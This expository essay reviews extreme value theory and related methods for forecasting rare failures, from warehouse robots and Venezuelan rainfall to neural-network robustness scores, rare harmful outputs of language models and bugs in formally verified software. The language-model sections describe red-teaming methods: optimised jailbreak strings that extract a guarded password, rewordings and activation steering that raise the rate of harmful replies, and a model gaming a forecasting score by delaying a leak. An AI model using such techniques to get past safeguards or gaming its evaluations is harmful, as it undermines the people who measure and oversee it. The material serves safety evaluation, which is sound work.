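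The typical overruns differ by about a millimetre, but the one-in-ten-million overrun is ten times as long in the last row as in the first. The robot can never reach the walkway if ξ = −0.2, but if ξ = 0.2, a fleet making a million stops a day would reach it about three times a day.

Fifty overruns are not enough to tell these tails apart. With k overruns, the usual estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k. If the true value is zero and k is 50, the standard error is 0.14, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.28 in each direction and includes all three rows of the table. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 in each direction would take about 400 overruns, or 40,000 stops. Even then, the one-in-ten-million overrun could be anywhere from 7 to 22 centimetres.

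Small samples also tend to make risks look smaller than they are. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, simulated samples of 20 to 50 exceedances and found that estimates of ξ were usually too low. Estimates of the scale were too high, which partly compensated, but extrapolation far into the tail still tended to underestimate extremes.

### What has to be true of the data

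More data would narrow the interval only if the formula describes the tail. For the formula to do so, the tail must be regular, the failures must come from a single mechanism or a representative mixture of mechanisms, conditions must be stable, and the measure of severity must mean the same thing at the extreme.

A tail that converges to a limiting form can still differ from that form at the threshold an engineer uses. Belzile and Davison warn that this makes some bias inevitable when extrapolating far beyond the data. For instance, a bell curve has ξ = 0 in the limit, but their formula gives about −0.13 for its top 1%. A tail with that shape would end 5.3 standard deviations above the mean, whereas a bell curve has no upper end. A higher threshold reduces the problem but leaves fewer observations. Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*,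 faced this choice when they estimated the worst discrimination a classifier might show. They needed a threshold high enough to keep ordinary cases out of the tail but low enough to leave enough cases to fit. In one example, 50 of 25,658 test cases exceeded the threshold.

The exceedances must also come from one mechanism, or from several in the proportions that will hold in future. Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, observe that analysts commonly treat their data as independent draws from one distribution even when several mechanisms produce the rare events. Suppose that ordinary overruns have ξ = 0 and a scale of 1 centimetre, but that one overrun in 1,000 happens on spilled oil, where the scale is 20 centimetres. The chance of reaching the walkway is then about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per stop, roughly 180,000 times the figure for ordinary overruns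 alone. A log of 50 overruns has a 95% chance of including none on oil, in which case the engineer would fit a curve that describes ordinary overruns well but leaves out those on oil.

Extrapolation also requires conditions to stay the same. Worn brakes or a move to a cold store could change ζ, σ and ξ together, and we couldn't estimate the new values from the old log.

Finally, engineers need a severity score that works as well for extreme failures as for moderate ones. If the robot's sensor measures overruns only up to 15 centimetres, or if people grade an AI model's answers from 1 to 10 and give a 10 to both rude answers and lethal ones, the scores cannot show how bad the worst failures are. Some failures also have no mild version. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a toy model in which the loss is zero until some property of the system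 crosses a critical value, and then it jumps. A record from before the jump contains only zeros, so there is no tail to fit.

### The Venezuelan rains of 1999

In December 1999 a storm hit the coast of Venezuela and caused floods and landslides that killed an estimated 30,000 people. The airport at Maiquetía recorded 410.4 millimetres of rain on 15 December, almost three times the previous daily record. *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) reports that forecasters had already applied simple extreme value techniques to the airport's records and found no particular cause for concern.

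The usual method was to fit a *Gumbel distribution*, the case ξ = 0, to the wettest day of each year. Fixing ξ at zero assumes much more than the theorem requires. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005), in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, say this habit arose partly for historical reasons and partly because many well-known distributions have ξ = 0 in the limit. They compared several analyses of the data from before the storm by calculating the *return period* of 410.4 millimetres, the average time between years with a day at least that wet.

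| Data | Shape | Treatment of uncertainty | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wettest day of each year | ξ = 0 | Best-fitting values only | 17.6 million years |
| Wettest day of each year | ξ = 0 | Average over plausible values | 2.17 million years |
| Wettest day of each year | ξ estimated | Best-fitting values only | 4,280 years |
| Wettest day of each year | ξ estimated | Average over plausible values | 660 years |
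| Daily rainfall, one season | ξ estimated | Average over plausible values | 260 years |
| Daily rainfall, two seasons | ξ estimated | Average over plausible values | 131 years |

*Analyses of rainfall at Maiquetía before the 1999 storm, from Sisson and colleagues.*

Letting the data determine ξ shortened the return period by a factor of about 4,000. Averaging over plausible values shortened it again, because the heaviest plausible tail dominates the average, much as the possibility of a flawed argument dominates the formula of Ord and colleagues. If the three tails in the robot example were equally likely, the chance of reaching the walkway would be about 10⁻⁶, almost all of it from ξ = 0.2. The last two analyses used every day with heavy rain, and the final one also let the wet and dry seasons have different tails. In the final analysis, which follows Coles and Pericchi, the chance of such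 a day within 50 years was about one in three, compared with about three in a million in the first.

The re-analysis was done after the disaster, when everyone knew which answers would look wrong. Sisson and colleagues tested one of its choices by letting the number of seasons vary, and the return period barely changed. But two of the three places they studied had already suffered a catastrophe, and methods that predict heavier tails will always look better in such places. Heavy-tailed methods can also overestimate extremes. For San Juan in Puerto Rico, their preferred method gave a 1,000-year daily rainfall of more than 1,400 millimetres, and hydrologists objected that such figures might be physically unrealistic. A physical limit on rainfall would be a stronger structural prior than the shape of the tail, but only if its value were known.

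The storm also seems to have violated the assumption that a single mechanism produces extreme rainfall. *Dragon-kings* (2012) describes a later analysis by Süveges and Davison that sorted the airport's extreme rainfall into three types. The 1999 storm belonged to a type with long rainy periods and a heavy tail, while the other large events came from local convection. The severity measurements were also incomplete. Sisson and colleagues mention that one extreme event in the Venezuelan record broke the rain gauge, so the next day's extreme rainfall is missing.

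### CLEVER and the staircase

A computer can draw half a million samples from a neural network in one session, while rainfall records take decades to accumulate. This made extreme value theory an attractive alternative to a proof, which takes more computation. Image classifiers are vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, which are images with small changes that make the classifier choose the wrong label. A successful attack shows that the smallest harmful change is no larger than the one it used, whereas a safety guarantee must establish a size below which no change is harmful.

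Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimated this size with a method called CLEVER. Let g(x) be the classifier's score for the correct label on image x, minus its score for a particular wrong label. The wrong label wins when g falls below zero. If g never changes faster than L per unit of distance near the original image x₀, no change smaller than g(x₀)/L can make the wrong label win. For example, if g(x₀) is 2 and L is 10, no change smaller than 0.2 can do so. The proof is valid if L, the *local Lipschitz constant*, really is the steepest slope of g near x₀.

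Finding the steepest slope exactly was impractical for large networks. CLEVER instead measured the slope at 1,024 random points near the image, kept the steepest, and repeated this 500 times. A slope with an upper limit suggests a tail with negative ξ, so CLEVER fitted such a tail to the 500 maxima and used its endpoint as the estimate of L.

The fit passed a standard statistical test for nearly all the images, and most of the scores were smaller than the changes that known attacks needed, as a lower bound has to be. But some scores were too high to be lower bounds, because an attack succeeded with a smaller change. This happened on up to 25% of the images for one network, Inception-v3, depending on which wrong label the attacker aimed for, and on at most 4% for two other networks.

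Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample was a network that first rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. Rounding turns a smooth slope into a staircase, which is flat everywhere except at the jumps. Random samples almost never land on a jump, so CLEVER would measure a slope of zero and give the network a high robustness score, even if the layers after the rounding were fragile. CLEVER requires the steepest slope to be finite, which is not true of a staircase, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. These meet the requirement, but they can be made so narrow that the chance of sampling any of them is arbitrarily small. Like the oil in the warehouse, the ramps are a second source of extremes that the sample misses.

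Six months later, Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intended CLEVER for designers who know how their own network processes its input. A designer who knows that the network rounds its input can ignore the rounding when calculating slopes, because the rounded image is nearly the same as the original. When they tried this on a large image classifier, the average score for randomly chosen wrong labels was 0.26 with rounding and 0.36 without it, so the rounding no longer created a false impression of safety.

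This worked for the staircase because everyone knew it was there. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates to users who knew what was flattening the slopes and could remove it. He was more worried about unnoticed numerical errors, since the method gives no warning when they spoil a score. The reply did not provide such a warning. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) agreed with Goodfellow, concluding that CLEVER has "a soundness problem".

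*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) later found that CLEVER was usually accurate. CLEVER's estimates were on average about 1% lower than those of a method that computes a guaranteed upper bound on the slope. But at one stage in the training of one network, CLEVER estimated the slope at about 127, while its estimates for every other stage were below 4. That estimate made the network look too fragile rather than too safe, but the guaranteed method was needed to show that it was wrong.

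### What the theory supports now

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still includes CLEVER among the methods for estimating slopes, and researchers continue to build safety checks on fitted tails. In *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025) designed a classifier that declines to answer when an input is unusually far from the training examples, using a fitted tail to define "unusually far". They prove that, with a chosen probability, an adversarial example must either trigger a refusal or involve a change larger than a certain size. The proof assumes that the fitted tail is correct and requires a limit on how fast the network's internal representation can change. The guarantee is useful only if the classes are far enough apart, which has to be checked for each network.

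Engelke and colleagues state that any statistical guarantee about a range with no observations needs an assumption beyond the data, and they recommend the regular tail as a mild one. Their review describes methods that let σ and ξ depend on measured conditions, so the forecast for a robot could vary with its load or the temperature of the floor. These methods help with causes that engineers have thought to measure, but they still assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. Their accuracy also depends on the number of extreme observations, which is much smaller than the number in the whole dataset.

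The theory is also harder to apply when several quantities, such as speed, load and slope, can be extreme together. The generalised Pareto distribution covers every case for a single quantity with a few parameters, but no equivalent exists for several, so analysts have to choose among several models of how the extremes depend on one another.

The theory also extends methods from other areas beyond the range of the data. *Conformal prediction*, for example, uses a set of past cases to produce ranges that contain the true answer with a guaranteed probability. With 999 past cases, it cannot guarantee an error rate below one in 1,000. Fitting a generalised Pareto tail makes lower rates possible, but the guarantee then holds only in the limit of large samples and under further assumptions.

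Engelke and colleagues also give the example of weather forecasting, where AI models trained on past weather do worse than physical models on record-breaking events. They attribute such failures to the flexibility of neural networks, which have almost no built-in assumptions about how the data arise and so can behave arbitrarily where there are no data.

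## How well do tail forecasts work on language models?

Language models are neural networks of this flexible kind, and their developers can test them on thousands or millions of prompts before the public sends them billions. If most test prompts produce no failure, a list of failures contains little to extrapolate from. But a language model usually picks each *token* (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can get a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer as the measure of severity that extrapolation needs.

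### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

The *elicitation probability* of a prompt, p, is the chance that the model's reply to it shows a particular behaviour. Developers can estimate p by sampling many replies. If the behaviour is writing one specific sentence, they can calculate p exactly by multiplying the model's probabilities for the tokens in it. The forecast then takes four steps:

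1. Draw test prompts from the same distribution as the deployment prompts and find p for each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability. The result is the forecast for the riskiest of n deployment prompts.

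Suppose that the highest of 1,000 elicitation probabilities is 10⁻⁴, the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶, and the eight between them lie on a straight line in ψ. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, between the top one in 100 prompts and the top one in 1,000. If the line continues, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000. The forecast for the highest probability among 100,000 prompts is therefore about 1.7%, although the highest among the test prompts was 0.01%.

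In extreme value theory, using a straight line means setting ξ to zero, as forecasters did with the Venezuelan rain. Jones and colleagues base this choice partly on an analogy with *scaling laws*, the regular way in which language models' errors fall as developers train them with more computing power. They suggest that searching through more prompts is like training for more steps. The analogy is not a derivation, so the argument for the method depends mostly on whether its forecasts come true.

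To test this, researchers had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to draw out instructions. They then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the untuned versions of both were to write a specific harmful sentence. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, 72% were. The true values differed by dozens of orders of magnitude, so being within a factor of ten is a stricter standard than it sounds.

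Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. It underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. They also forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful reply if the model answers each prompt once. That chance can be high even when each prompt's risk is low. For example, 100,000 prompts with a probability of 10⁻⁵ each have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful reply in total.

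| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

*Average error in orders of magnitude, from Jones and colleagues. The first row covers all test sizes and the other two cover tests of 1,000 prompts.*

A model can give the same instructions in many ways, so the probability of one sentence is only a rough substitute for the probability of harm. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

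Anthropic released these models in 2024, and the results may not hold for newer ones. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, and the test and deployment prompts always came from the same source.

### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error of such a forecast into three main terms.

The *rank term* is noise that arises because the method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as one that about one prompt in 1,000 reaches, when in a particular test it might really be a one-in-300 or a one-in-5,000 score. The noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, and it tends to make the forecast too high. If a tail is perfectly straight and the deployment is 100 times larger than the test, the average forecast equals the highest score expected from a deployment 4.6 times larger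 than the actual one. This fits Jones and colleagues' remark that their forecasts were slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. Placing the ten scores differently on the plot can remove this bias, but the noise remains.

The *curvature term* appears when the tail is not straight. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than the line implies, and too high if it is lighter.

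The *occupancy term* appears when the deployment contains a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test happens to lack. It always lowers the forecast. The same thing happened in the warehouse example, where the log of ordinary overruns included none caused by spilled oil.

A game in which a language model guards a password shows how easily this happens. The model's instructions contain the password and forbid revealing it, and every prompt tries to extract it. Most of the prompts are moderately hard to resist, but 0.32% end in a string of text that an algorithm has optimised to break this particular model. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast from 44 test prompts to 891 deployment prompts. For independent draws, the chance that the test contains no optimised prompt is:

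(1 − 0.0032)⁴⁴ ≈ 87%

The chance that the deployment contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0032)⁸⁹¹ ≈ 94%

Both happen about 82% of the time. The problem was slightly worse in the experiment itself, because each password had 935 prompts, exactly 3 of them optimised, which were split at random between the test and the deployment. The chance of all three landing in the test, leaving none for the deployment, was only about 1 in 10,000. Whenever the test has no optimised prompts, the line describes only the ordinary ones, however well it fits them.

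A bigger test helps only if the deployment does not grow with it. If one prompt in a hundred million triggers a failure, a test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of producing no failures, while a deployment of ten billion prompts would produce about a hundred.

Schwarzer and Niekum designed the password game to produce this error, so it cannot show how common the error is. They therefore also tried the forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts). In one set of prompts, which they chose because the error was large, the highest probability was 3.2% and the forecast was about 0.05%. Either a heavy tail or a missing kind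 of prompt could make the forecast too low. The prompts in the earlier study came from one AI model following one instruction for each substance, so they were probably much more alike than real users' prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum prove that a close match between test prompts and deployment prompts does not guarantee an accurate tail forecast. However small the difference between two distributions on two standard measures, the KL divergence and the 1-Wasserstein distance, the gap between their tails can be arbitrarily large if the deployment is big enough. Suppose the two sets of prompts differ only in that one deployment prompt in a million is of a new and risky kind. The KL divergence of the test distribution from the deployment distribution is then at most about 0.000001. But ten million deployment prompts will include about ten of the new kind, and the worst of those may be far riskier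 than anything the forecast allows for.

### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster that uses only common prompts can succeed. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make its highest scores easier to forecast. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, fit the line to the test scores, and measure how far the highest deployment scores are from it. They then adjust the model to reduce the squared error.

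Without constraints, this training can improve the forecast by making the model worse. In one run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score.

With that safeguard, the squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, so the typical error became about eight times smaller. Training the model directly not to leak, or correcting the forecasts afterwards with a fitted formula, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a small simulated grid without stepping on traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14 there, but ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method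 did better only when the fitted correction was added to both, with a reduction by a factor of 52 compared with 26 for ordinary training.

Some of the improvement has little to do with predictability. The training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude and narrowed the spread of scores in the tail, which shrinks any error in forecasting them. In a harder version of the password game, the main method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185, but on a measure that adjusts for the narrower spread, the error became about five times larger. A developer may not mind, since they wanted a model that almost never leaks, but in that case the method is working mainly as safety training. A gentler version keeps the scores and their spread close to their original values. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the WildChat prompts,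 and most of that improvement remained after adjusting for spread.

A model can also learn to game the score. In the password game, the score depends only on the first token of the reply, so a model could improve its score by moving the leak to a later token. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a model with 4 billion parameters. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them after the first token, and the trained version leaked it in none. This is good evidence against a kind of gaming that the researchers had thought to look for.

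The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. More importantly, they tested it on new prompts of the same kinds as those in its training set. The training sets included prompts with optimised strings, so the model could learn to handle them. Nobody has shown that the occupancy term is any smaller than before for kinds of prompts missing from the training sets.

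### Searching for failures and reweighting them

The alternative to extrapolating from mild cases is *importance sampling*, which draws cases from a distribution that makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. If a case x has probability p(x) normally and q(x) under the new distribution, a failure on x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples. Suppose failures normally occur once in 10,000 cases but make up a tenth of the cases drawn from q. Then 500 samples contain about 50 failures, each with a weight of about 1/1,000, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 10⁻⁴. Ordinary sampling would probably find no failures in 500 attempts.

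Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea on small models with one, two or four layers. They fed in random strings of tokens and asked how often the model's first choice for the next token would be a particular rare token. They chose tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured on about 4.3 billion inputs, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

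Importance sampling relies on a search to find inputs that trigger the failure. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate that code's probability as zero. Treating the code as random immediately gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

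Their second approach, *activation extrapolation*, needs no triggering input. It uses a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. The best version splits the final activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. 65,536 real inputs give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. If extreme values of the two parts tend to occur together on real inputs, mixing separates them, and the estimate can miss the failures they cause. If those values never occur together on real inputs, the estimate includes failures that cannot happen.

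Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. However, Wu and Hilton scored the methods only after adjusting each one's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their scoring rule could not handle estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison with a rule that can score a zero. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and that activation extrapolation overestimated probabilities, especially for those tokens.

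Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that estimates the chance of a failure in stages. For instance, it can split a one-in-a-million event into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. Its estimates were less biased than those of activation extrapolation, and they scored as well or better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, activation extrapolation scored better because it tends to overestimate. The staged method assumes that a fitted distribution describes the activations, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any real input. Parulekar and Liu regard its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

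### Failures that depend on the luck of the draw

In those experiments the model always chose its most likely token, so the only randomness was in the input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often randomly sampled replies are harmful. It tests five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random replies to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

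Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations in a direction that makes refusals less likely. They sample replies from this version and reweight them as above. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

This requires the unsafe version to be able to give every reply the original could. Blending in some of the original model ensures that, but some replies may still be too rare to turn up in a few hundred samples. The estimate will probably leave out any failures of the original model that the shift does not encourage. It also leaves out harmful replies that the judge, itself an AI model, fails to recognise. The experiments covered single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. The method also needs access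 to the model's internal workings, which outside testers often lack.

An accurate estimate for one prompt may also be of little use for predicting the next. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword the requests, without trying to make them more likely to draw a harmful answer. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

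They then used 30% of the reworded prompts to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the prompts were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, divided at random, so almost every request in the 70% also appeared in the 30% in different words. The test contained few, if any, new kinds of request, so it could not reveal an occupancy error.

*Logit path extrapolation*, another method from 2026, also starts from an unsafe version of the model, but it extrapolates instead of reweighting. *Logits* are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The method blends the logits of the original and unsafe models in different proportions and measures how often each blend complies with a harmful request. It then extends the trend to the original model alone, where compliance may be too rare to observe. For Qwen3 4B, the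 logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as the original model's share of the blend rose.

In one test, the method had to pick out the prompts that the model would answer harmfully at least once in 100,000 attempts. It matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies, but the test measured how well it sorts prompts, not how accurate its probabilities are. The straight line is an observed regularity and may not hold for other models or behaviours. Even where it holds, it follows the kind of failure that is common in the unsafe version. Suppose that the unsafe version answers a dangerous request with a plain list of steps, while most of the original model's rare harmful replies are stories in which a character explains the steps. The blends would produce more lists as the unsafe share rose, so the extended line would estimate how often the original writes lists, not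 how often it answers harmfully.

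## Where do formally verified programs still fail?

A proof about a program covers every input, so it doesn't depend on how well test inputs match real ones, as a tail forecast for a language model does. Programmers have proved theorems about compilers, operating systems and database servers, and other people have spent years looking for bugs in the verified programs. Their findings show which assumptions behind the proofs fail in practice.

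### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A *proof assistant* is a program for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Two of the best known are Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). Lean (2026) gives the example of lean-zip, an AI-written Lean version of the compression library zlib. One of its theorems states that for any data up to a chosen size:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

This claim is narrower than it seems, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. Other theorems or tests have to rule out such functions.

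Such theorems often have conditions too. The compiler CompCert translates source code in the language C into instructions for a processor. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux, 2022), its theorem guarantees that the compiled code behaves as the source code should, provided that CompCert finishes compiling the program and the program never does anything that C leaves undefined. Reading past the end of an array is undefined in C, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a program that does this.

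Everything that a proof takes for granted is its *trusted base*. *QED at Large* (2020) traces the idea to Rushby, who proposed in 1981 that the security of a whole system could rest on a small part of it. The trusted base of a verified program usually includes:

- the specification
- the models of the programming language, the operating system and the processor
- the proof checker and the scripts that run it
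- the compiler, libraries, operating system and hardware that run the finished program

In a proof assistant, a short program called the *kernel* checks each finished proof, so people or AI models can search for proofs by any method they like. A bad search method can waste time, but a correct kernel will still reject a wrong proof.

The rest of the trusted base is harder to shrink. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists what CompCert's users have to trust besides the kernel, including the tool that turns Rocq definitions into a runnable program, the formal description of C, and some unverified steps at the beginning and end of compilation. It also lists bugs found in these parts. For example, the model omitted the fact that two instructions overwrite certain registers, the processor's small internal stores.

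### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that a proof can never guarantee how a program will perform. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, which they can learn about only by observation. In the notation from the robot arm example, an engineer can prove that M lies inside S, but no proof can show that R lies inside M.

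Fetzer's article caused a furious argument, which Barwise tried to calm in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Bevier, Smith and Young had replied that the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter. They wanted accurate predictions rather than mathematical certainty, and thought Fetzer's reasoning would make physics impossible too. Dobson and Randell blamed both sides. They thought verification researchers had oversold their work, since a proof shows only that certain kinds of error cannot occur.

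Barwise agreed with Fetzer about the limit but not about its importance. All applied mathematics has the same limit, and models of computers are better than most. Barwise worried more about models of the computer's surroundings, especially its users, and called modelling the computer or the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison.

McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, distinguished two kinds of specification using the example of a program that tells aircraft when to land. One could say which instructions the program must give in response to which signals, and whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. The other could say that the aircraft must land safely, which also depends on the sensors and radio working, the pilots obeying and every aircraft using the system.

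Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offered a much shorter refutation of the claim that nobody can verify a real program. If the specification is a statement that is always true, proving that a real program meets it takes one step. This refutes the claim, but only with a specification that nobody would want.

These arguments could not settle how often the gap between model and machine causes trouble, so somebody had to look for bugs in verified programs.

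### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which coordinate by following a *protocol*, a set of rules for exchanging messages. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement correctly. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested it with simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs.

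| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer between verified code and operating system | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Bugs found by Fonseca and colleagues.*

The layer in the first row, called the *shim*, sends messages and saves files on behalf of the verified code. Developers wrote it by hand and made mistaken assumptions about the operating system. In Verdi, for instance, the shim discarded its old saved data before safely writing the new data, so a crash between the two steps could lose both.

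One of Chapar's bugs breaks the main property that its authors had proved, *causal consistency*. Roughly, this means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. Chapar's servers send each other updates by UDP, a simple network protocol that can deliver the same packet twice. Suppose that clients A, B and C use different servers:

1. A sets an entry called "key" to "NA", and then changes it to "Request".
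2. B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" in a second entry.
3. C's server receives all three updates in order.
4. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update to C's server.
5. The server checks whether it has already applied everything that this update depends on. It has, so it applies the update again, and "key" goes back to "NA".
6. C reads "Reply" in the second entry but finds "NA" in "key".

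C can now see the answer but not the question. The algorithm was designed for a reliable network, where the check in step 5 is enough. The theorem was true, but it relied on a model that excluded something the real network could do. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as their model requires, and suggested fixes such as not using UDP.

The bugs in the specifications caused no wrong behaviour, but they would have let other bugs pass verification. IronFleet contains code to stop a server from carrying out the same request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require this protection. IronFleet's developers said they knew of the omission and did not consider it a bug. In Chapar, a check in an example program could never fail, because it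 tested a condition that the line above had already established.

The worst of the tool bugs made IronFleet's verifier approve any program. The package included incompatible libraries, which crashed the prover. The script controlling the verification read a message reporting no errors and stopped reading before the next message, which reported the crash.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none. In one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. They suggest that verification helps because it adds redundancy. A verified component can violate its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification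 or the verifier has a fault that hides that mistake.

A function that Verdi's tools generated from verified code crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function's logic was correct, but it ran out of a kind of memory that the proof treated as unlimited.

Proving the design and then writing the code by hand gives much less protection. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a machine-checked proof of its design, but many companies use unverified versions of it. In 2026, Lim and colleagues at Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, reported finding bugs in every version they tested. Raft's design assumes that a server finishes handling one message before starting the next. To save time, HashiCorp's version handles the leader's regular "heartbeat" messages in parallel with other messages. If a heartbeat from a new leader arrives while the old leader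 is halfway through recording a change, that change can end up labelled as if the new leader had made it. Servers can then permanently disagree about which change came next.

### A compiler and a compression library

CompCert had already undergone a longer search for bugs. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote a generator of random C programs and compiled each one with several compilers. If the compiled versions gave different outputs, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, whereas some of the voting programs that Knight and Leveson tested did.

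Testers found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified part that first reads the source. One of them made the compiler treat "−1 ≤ (1 && x)" as false, although the right-hand side is always 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. These did no harm because the assembler rejected the oversized numbers, as CompCert's developers had expected.

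In every other compiler, the tests also found bugs in the middle stages, which rewrite a program to make it faster. CompCert's middle stages are verified, and the same tests found no bugs in them in about six years of processor time. The tests were not exhaustive, because the random programs contained no strings or floating-point numbers. CompCert's main developer responded to the reports by verifying more of the front end.

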